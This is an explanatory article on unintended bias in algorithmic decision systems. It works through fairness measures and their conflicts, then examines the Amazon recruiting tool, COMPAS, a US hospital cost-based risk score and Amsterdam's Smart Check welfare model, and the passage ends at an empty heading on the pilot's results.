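# Unintended bias in AI systems, and the tools for auditing and monitoring it

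## How bias enters an AI system and how it is measured

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to hire, which patients need extra care, which benefit claims to investigate and who sees an advert. Many of these systems are statistical models that estimate something about a person, such as the chance of repaying a loan. Their estimates can show unintended bias, meaning that they systematically disadvantage a group without the system's makers or users intending it. Such bias matters most legally when it affects a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment.

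After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers who studied school and employment tests argued over how to define fairness numerically. The debate had faded without agreement by the end of the 1970s, but it resumed in 2016, when journalists alleged that a risk score used in US courts was racially biased.

### From past cases to decisions

To build a model of this kind, developers collect records of past cases. Each record contains features, which are facts available at the time of the decision (such as years of experience or the words on a CV), and a value for the target variable, or label, which is the quantity the model has to predict. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Because the procedure is designed only to improve this match, any regularity in the records that helps can end up in the model,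 whether or not the developers would approve of it.

For a new person, the model computes a score from the features. The organisation turns the score into a decision, usually with a threshold. Everyone who scores above it gets, for example, a visit from an inspector or an interview. The organisation chooses the threshold, because the data do not determine where it should go. Moving it changes who suffers from the model's mistakes.

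Bias can enter at any of these steps, and five routes account for most of what follows.

- Past decisions that were themselves biased: Amazon built a recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's".
- Unrepresentative data: a face recognition system that has learned mainly from light-skinned faces makes more mistakes on dark-skinned ones.
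- A badly chosen target variable: a hospital risk score predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were.
- Features that act as proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for something else: where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode gives a model much of the information that a field for race would.
- Use in conditions unlike those of training: an employer takes a model that learned from office workers in one city and ranks warehouse applicants in another with it.

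The Amazon case shows how hard it can be to separate these routes. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on interviews with five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon wrote programs that read CVs and rated candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. By 2015, the company knew that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts favoured men. Besides penalising the word "women's" (as in "women's chess club captain"), the models downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants shared, and favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and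 "captured".

Dastin attributes the bias to the CVs, most of which came from men, but does not report what label the models learned to predict, and the diagnosis depends on that label. If it was whom Amazon's recruiters had chosen, the penalty on "women's" may well reflect the recruiters' own preferences. If the models instead scored how closely a CV resembled those of earlier candidates, a shortage of women in the records could have produced the penalty without any unfair decision. The verbs are proxies for sex. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but the language of a CV still contained plenty of other clues to sex. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. It is unclear how many women the tool harmed, if any. Amazon said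 its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but did not rely solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they looked.

Use in unfamiliar conditions is the hardest of the five routes to detect before launch, because the training records don't show it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points to data that shift over time, users who change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and unplanned uses. A change in the people a system is used on, or in how their features relate to outcomes, is usually called drift.

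### The basic measures

An invented example can define the common measures of bias. An employer wants to avoid hiring people who will leave within a year, so it plans to reject every applicant a model flags as likely to leave. As a trial, it first hires all 2,000 applicants from two groups, regardless of the flags. After a year, it counts how many flagged and unflagged people in each group have left.

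| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left within a year | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and left | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged, but stayed | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged, but left | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and stayed | 350 | 740 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here the favourable decision is not being flagged, so the rate is 50% in group A and 80% in group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group A, it is 50/80, or 0.625. An employer can compute both figures on the day it makes its decisions, because neither depends on who actually left.

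US employment practice uses the four-fifths rule as a threshold for the impact ratio. The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A working definition of adverse impact is therefore an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant. Group A's ratio of 0.625 easily meets this definition with 1,000 people in each group. If each group had only ten people, with five selected from Group A and eight from the other group, the ratio would be the same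 but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that liability for unequal effects, without regard to an employer's likely intent, pushes employers to take race into account to avoid being sued. It reads the statute as imposing liability for unequal effects only where they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, although selection statistics can still be one piece of evidence for it. That reading would leave most unintended bias in hiring outside this part of the law. However, the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face claims over unequal effects, according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away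 From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The EEOC has also planned to rescind its own interpretive part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

The remaining measures compare the model's flags with what happened afterwards. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the model flags. In group A, the model flagged 150 of the 500 people who stayed, or 30%. In group B, it flagged 60 of the 800 who stayed, or 7.5%. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags. It is 70% in both groups, so the false negative rate, the share the model misses, is 30%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait. It is also 70% in both groups (350 of 500 in group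 A and 140 of 200 in group B).

Calibration concerns scores. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score turn out to have the trait equally often whichever group they belong to. If 70% of the group A applicants who score 8 go on to leave, so do 70% of the group B applicants who score 8. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that calibration and equal precision look much alike and are different conditions: a calibrated score can still give unequal precision above a given threshold, because the groups may be spread differently over the scores above it. The employer's model fails the other way round. Its precision is equal, but among applicants without a flag 30% leave in group A and 7.5% in group B, so the absence of a flag means different things in the two groups. (Those percentages coincide with the false positive rates only because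 precision and detection rate happen to be equal here.)

### Why the measures conflict

Someone in group A who would have stayed is four times as likely to be rejected as a similar person in group B. Yet a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model catches the same share of leavers in each. Whether the model is biased depends on which of these facts one thinks matters, and for arithmetic reasons, better engineering will not generally resolve that disagreement.

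Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that has the trait, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision and TPR for the detection rate. Correct flags then make up p × TPR of the group. Because correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, wrong flags must make up p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group without the trait, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

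With PPV and TPR both at 0.7, the last two factors multiply to 0.3. A group with a base rate of 50% has p/(1 − p) = 1, so its false positive rate is 30%. A group with a base rate of 20% has p/(1 − p) = 0.25, so its false positive rate is 7.5%.

Chouldechova showed from this formula that if two groups have different base rates and a model is equally precise for both, its false positive rate and its detection rate cannot both be equal across the groups. A model that never raised a false flag would be an exception, but predictions about what people will do are not that accurate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for calibration at about the same time.

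The employer can't equalize precision, false positive rates and detection rates all at once, and Chouldechova sets out the options. The employer could hold precision at 70% and bring group A's false positive rate down to 7.5%. By the formula, the detection rate in group A would then be 17.5%, so the model would catch about 88 of the 500 leavers there instead of 350. Alternatively, the employer could give up equal precision by letting the false positive rate in group B rise to 30% while keeping detection at 70%. The error rates would then match, but group B would have 240 wrong flags instead of 60, only 37% of the flags there would be right, and nobody in group A would be better off. Less crude versions of this option use a separate threshold for each group, and Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal precision may be the best course in at least some cases. For a US employer, though, a separate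 threshold for each race means deciding partly by race, which the Office of Legal Counsel objects to.

Equal selection rates can also conflict with equal precision. If the model flagged the same share of both groups and detected leavers equally well in each, its precision would be two and a half times as high in group A as in group B, because leavers are two and a half times as common in group A.

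### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict came to public notice through COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an investigation of the tool by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. To count errors, it used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. It treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

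Among Black defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had flagged 805 of 1,795, a false positive rate of 45%. Among white defendants who were not arrested again, it had flagged 349 of 1,488, or 23%. Of the defendants who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

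Northpointe replied that precision was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, tested calibration by race and found that COMPAS passed that too. The two sides could disagree without either miscalculating, because the base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, false negative rates, or both.

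ProPublica's counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap was unavoidable. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times that for white defendants. In the formula, the difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.6, and the difference in detection rates (72% against 52%) contributes another 1.4. The slightly higher precision for Black defendants partly offsets these. Equal precision therefore made some imbalance unavoidable for Northpointe, but it did not require this particular one.

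Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold too low. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained when the threshold was raised to 7, and among defendants with few prior offences. The odds of a false flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, and 1.7 times as high after it.

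*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a flaw in how ProPublica put together its two-year dataset, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The flaw changes precision and the base rates but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's headline finding, which rests on those two rates, is therefore less affected than the precision figures that people quote against it.

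A badly chosen target variable affects every bias measure that relies on outcomes, as well as the model itself. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but the data record arrests. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to federal figures cited by Chouldechova, so many people recorded as law-abiding may have offended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the base rates are wrong by different amounts, and so are the precision, calibration and error rates computed from them.

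The choice of which measure to prioritise depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the gap between the longest and shortest penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and a twelve-month gap between the penalties, Black defendants who would not reoffend get about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not. Where a flag brings help instead, such as a place on a programme meant to reduce reoffending, a false positive does little harm to the person, but a miss may do a good deal. A judge who reads a score as a probability has reason to care about calibration by sex as well as by race. ProPublica found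 that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so the same score overstated the risk for women relative to men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

Auditors therefore have to state which measure they use, and why it suits the decision, before they report any result. Vadlamani and colleagues draw the same lesson from COMPAS, noting that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when there is no agreed criterion.

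### Audits, monitoring and access

An audit is a check of a system against a stated standard at one point in time. It is internal if the system's owner carries it out and external if outsiders do. Amazon discovered internally that its tool favoured men, and the public learned of this only because people talked to a reporter. ProPublica's study of COMPAS was external.

Outsiders usually have less access to an AI system than the company's own teams, who can inspect the model and the data it learned from. This is called white-box access. Vadlamani and colleagues classify academic researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users as normally having black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs but not inspect the model or its data. Hired auditors and regulators often fall in between, with documents and some controlled testing, though regulators sometimes get full access.

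The biases an auditor can find depend a good deal on what the auditor has access to. With black-box access, the natural method is the paired test, which changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Submitting two copies of a CV, one with "women's chess club captain" and the other with "chess club captain", would have exposed the Amazon tool's penalty for the word "women's". The test would have missed the tool's preference for "executed" and "captured" unless the auditor already suspected those verbs. Someone who could inspect the weights the models gave to each term would have had a much better chance of finding it. ProPublica could neither inspect nor query COMPAS, but it had real scores and later arrest records for thousands of people, and querying the system would not have supplied the arrest records.

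Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system while it is in use. An audit, whether before or after launch, describes the system on one date and cannot detect later drift. But monitoring is limited to the data available, and outcomes arrive late or not at all. The employer in the example could recompute its selection rates every week, but it would have to wait a year to compute its false positive rate. Once it began to reject the applicants whom the model flagged, it would never learn which of them would have stayed.

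## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Auditors rarely get a system's scores, the data behind them and a record of what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had all three for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study of a commercial score that US hospitals use to find patients who need extra care. This let them show that the score was biased against Black patients and trace the bias to the variable it was designed to predict.

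### What the score was for

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on software to suggest who should get one. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The one in the study is among the largest and most typical.

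Ideally a hospital would choose the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but that benefit is hard to estimate for each patient. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they try to predict need. Because no database records need directly, the manufacturer of this score used each patient's total medical costs in the coming year as the target variable. The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medication and detailed costs, but the manufacturer left out race.

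Obermeyer and colleagues studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The health system automatically referred anyone who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctor information from medical and insurance records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

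### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in long-run blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

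Yet the model was good at predicting cost, the task its manufacturer had set. Patients with the same score had similar costs the following year, whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The problem was that Black patients cost less than similarly sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap averaged $1,801 a year, and it was still $1,144 among patients with the same particular conditions. To take an invented example, suppose each condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly costs, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less. A white patient with three conditions then costs $6,000, but Black patients reach $6,000 only when they average 3.9 conditions. A model that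 predicts cost perfectly gives them all the same score.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the spending gap. Other possible causes discussed in the study include problems with transport, jobs and childcare that make it harder for poorer patients to see a doctor, discrimination by doctors, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. The study doesn't separate these causes, but the score would be biased whichever of them was responsible. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they were getting care late.

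To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took the white patient just above the 97th percentile and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why the usual checks would have passed it

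The industry judged such tools by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used cost to measure accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one. The score would also have passed a check of calibration by race if the auditor had used cost as the outcome.

Selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample (counting each patient once for every year of data) but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile. That means roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients were above it, an impact ratio of about 0.63 with white patients as the less favoured group. Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, so even a biased score selected them more often. Average spending on them was also higher, at $8,442 against $7,540, so comparing averages by race would not have revealed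 that the health system was spending too little on Black patients for their level of illness.

A paired test on race would have found nothing at all, because race was not an input.

The researchers found the bias by checking the score's calibration against a second outcome, the number of chronic conditions. At the same score, patients in the two groups had roughly the same average cost but different average numbers of chronic conditions. This check requires health records linked to the scores and can't be done with the score's inputs and outputs alone.

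*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) calls this kind of mistake "proxy failure" and argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test, since cost is reliable and well measured. That is probably true of a test on all patients together, because sicker patients generally cost more. Comparing cost with illness separately for each race would have revealed the problem, and Obermeyer and colleagues did something close to this.

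### Changing the target

Because the researchers had the underlying data, they could also test whether the choice of target caused the bias. They trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models all left out race and used the same training method, differing only in their target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

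| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ modestly in predictive performance, but the racial makeup of the patients they select varies greatly. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black.

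Even a hospital that cared only about its budget had a reason to choose a target other than total cost, though the manufacturer could defend that target on the grounds that the programme exists partly to save money. According to the evidence the paper reviews, these programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs are therefore a better guide to savings than total costs. The total-cost model predicts avoidable costs little better than the chronic-conditions model does, and worse than the model trained on them.

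The table also shows that when the researchers actually changed the target, the Black share of the top group was 26.7%, not 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance, and that replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white ones. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) therefore overstates the effect when it presents 46.5% as what would have happened if the manufacturer had replaced cost with a closer measure of need.

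Doctors did little to correct the score. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The paper describes doctors as undoing a small part of the bias, though by its own significance test the difference could easily be chance. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores, 26.9% of the group would have been Black.

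The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The two teams then replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement is to be expected, since the new target includes health and chronic conditions are a measure of health. The test also used past data. The paper describes a plan to build improved measures into a later version of the product, but does not report one in use.

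### Should an audit question the objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu use this case to raise a general objection to audits. They argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen what to predict may certify an unequal policy. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice about the objective becomes a technical target, passes a set of compliance metrics and is presented to the public with an auditor's authority. This can happen without any auditor intending it. They want every consequential audit to establish who defined the problem, what alternatives they considered and why the chosen proxy represents the underlying goal. They also want auditors to ask who controls the system, who benefits, who bears its errors and whether the people affected can contest a decision.

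The hospital score supports much of this, but a documentation requirement might not have been enough. The manufacturer could have written, truthfully, that it used future cost because cost was well measured, related to need and standard in the industry. Data on illness, broken down by race, were needed to show how much harm the choice did. Obermeyer and colleagues questioned whether cost measured need, but they took for granted that the neediest patients benefit most from the programme.

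Any target that replaces cost is also a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is "no single, precise way to measure" health. A chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, and the Black patients in their study had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources as well as disease. If Black patients' conditions more often go unrecorded, the true gap in illness is wider than the recorded 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their needs. Direct measurements help, but some are also biased. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are not equally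 accurate across racial groups.

This reply limits what an audit can establish, but comparing targets is still useful. Diagnoses and blood tests have different weaknesses, and here both showed that cost understated Black patients' needs. An auditor with this evidence can't certify any target as correct, but can show that the one in use is worse than an available alternative. The comparison is harder when every candidate label comes from the institution's own past decisions, as with a fraud model trained on past investigations.

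Software may make such comparisons easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool based on how readily a model can learn a target from each group's records. Its developers tried it on the problem from the Obermeyer study and report that records from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. However, they already knew which target was least biased, and the tool can only choose among targets that someone has collected.

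### Whether hospitals check now

Tools for this job are still common. In a 2025 survey, 59% of US hospitals said they used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating at least some of their models for bias in 2024. Another 21% did not know whether their hospital had done so. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report these checks. The hospitals reported this information themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half of those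 surveyed in 2024 did not respond.

According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), which uses the same survey, hospitals report how much of their predictive AI they have evaluated for accuracy, evaluated for bias and monitored after launch, using their own data. None of these categories covers the choice of target, so we can learn little about it from the figures. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated a cost score for bias even if it had only tested the score's calibration against cost and found no difference by race.

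Hospitals often depend on a vendor to learn what a model predicts. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their health record software. Since January 2025, federally certified record software has had to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, including its intended use, training data, known risks and method of validation. Learning that a vendor had validated a measure of need against cost would at least have given a hospital committee reason to ask about it.

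That duty ends on 28 December 2026 under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office that runs the certification programme. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's reasons: clinicians rarely read the information while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the requirement, and some pointed out that the information's real readers were the staff who buy and oversee software. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but small ones may lack both the bargaining power to get them and the staff to use them.

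In 2026 the office's parent department narrowed the legal protection against unequal effects by eliminating disparate impact as a way to determine discrimination under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the change. A score that leaves out race and predicts cost equally well for everyone shows little sign of intent to discriminate, so a case against it would have to rest largely on its effects.

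## A welfare fraud model that passed its bias tests and failed in its pilot

Researchers studying the hospital score could compare cost with diagnoses and blood tests, but a welfare office has no such second record. It discovers a serious error in an application only if its staff investigate, so a model built to find these errors has to learn from the applications staff chose to examine. Amsterdam built such a model, called Smart Check, between 2019 and 2023. The city tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found, but then found bias in the opposite direction when the model scored live applications.

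Two accounts give most of the detail. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, tested the model over eight months. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), available from the Pulitzer Center, is the story its reporters wrote with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

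### What Smart Check decided

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

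The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first reading. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The model computed a risk score from 15 features and flagged any application above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the model, the data covered the applicant's address and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so staff can see which facts raised a score.

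When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city trained these employees not to defer to the model, and assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

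City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Staff dropped age and several other variables in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. That figure understates the share of applications the model was meant to flag, because it was meant to flag serious mistakes as well as fraud. However, an honest mistake is a weaker reason than fraud for intruding on people.

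### What investigation records leave out

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Such records contain outcomes only for people who were investigated, so nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed among everyone else. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. The investigated cases were also unrepresentative. More than half of those in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the city's beneficiaries.

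Caseworkers' habits can affect the labels a model is trained on. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 100 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers investigate Dutch applicants on slight suspicion, so they open 120 cases and find 40 errors. They investigate non-Dutch applicants only on strong suspicion, and find 40 errors in 60 cases. In the records, a third of the Dutch cases and two thirds of the non-Dutch cases contain an error. A model trained on these records will rate non-Dutch applicants as twice as risky, although both groups have the same error rate. It will cause more innocent non-Dutch than Dutch people to be investigated, whereas the caseworkers investigated more innocent Dutch people (80 against 20).

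Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam. The city checked its existing process and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. Neither account draws the connection, and other causes are possible. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that the model could also pick up bias more directly. If caseworkers had more often been mistaken about a particular ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

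The city admitted that its staff could also interpret the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively, so two investigators might have labelled the same application differently. Its data scientists already knew about these problems. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual for staff who build models, identifies training data as the main source of bias and warns that removing sensitive features often fails to remove skewed outcomes.

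### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
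| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and Dutch applicants on the last, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch applicants merited investigation. Because these base rates differ so much, the city could not equalize all the measures and had to choose among them, the same problem that underlay the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica.

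It chose the second row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear this burden equally. They rejected the last row because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also more practical when labels are scarce, because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate, in the third row, requires them for everyone else as well.

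A model can wrongly flag the same share of each group and still be more likely to flag innocent people in one group than in the other. If this model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, on these base rates an applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 37% chance of being flagged if they were non-Dutch and a 28% chance if they were Dutch.

By the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

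### How reweighting works

The team tried to correct the nationality gap by reweighting the training data so that some records counted more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the other two groups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of the 1,000 investigations in the training data were merited. A common way to set the weights is to calculate how many records there would be for each combination of nationality and outcome if the two were unrelated, then divide by the actual number. Since 60% of all investigations were merited, the expected number among the 600 Western cases is 360. Only 300 were merited, so each of those 300 records gets a weight of 360/300, or 1.2.

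| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Western, did not | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, did not | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |

Before weighting, 50% of Western and 75% of non-Western cases merited investigation. Afterwards, the figure is 60% for both.

This matters even though nationality is not an input to the model, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Suppose that 200 of the 400 non-Western applicants and 100 of the 600 Western ones have several addresses on file, and that within each group having several addresses is unrelated to errors. In the raw records, 67% of people with several addresses merited investigation, compared with 57% of everyone else, so the model will treat extra addresses as a warning sign. In the weighted records, both figures are 60%,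 so extra addresses no longer predict whether someone merits investigation.

Reweighting adds no information about who really made errors. The calculation is the same whether the original gap came from caseworkers' habits or was real, so the weights may remove either a distortion or a true difference.

On the city's test data, the correction made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and men remained more likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse also found that the correction substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction widened that gap too, which the city had not tested for.

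Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could continue "because it was fair". In the register entry, the city likewise claims that the model is better than staff at picking cases and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city left both claims in when it last edited the entry, in September 2025, with the model marked as out of use.

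### What happened in the pilot

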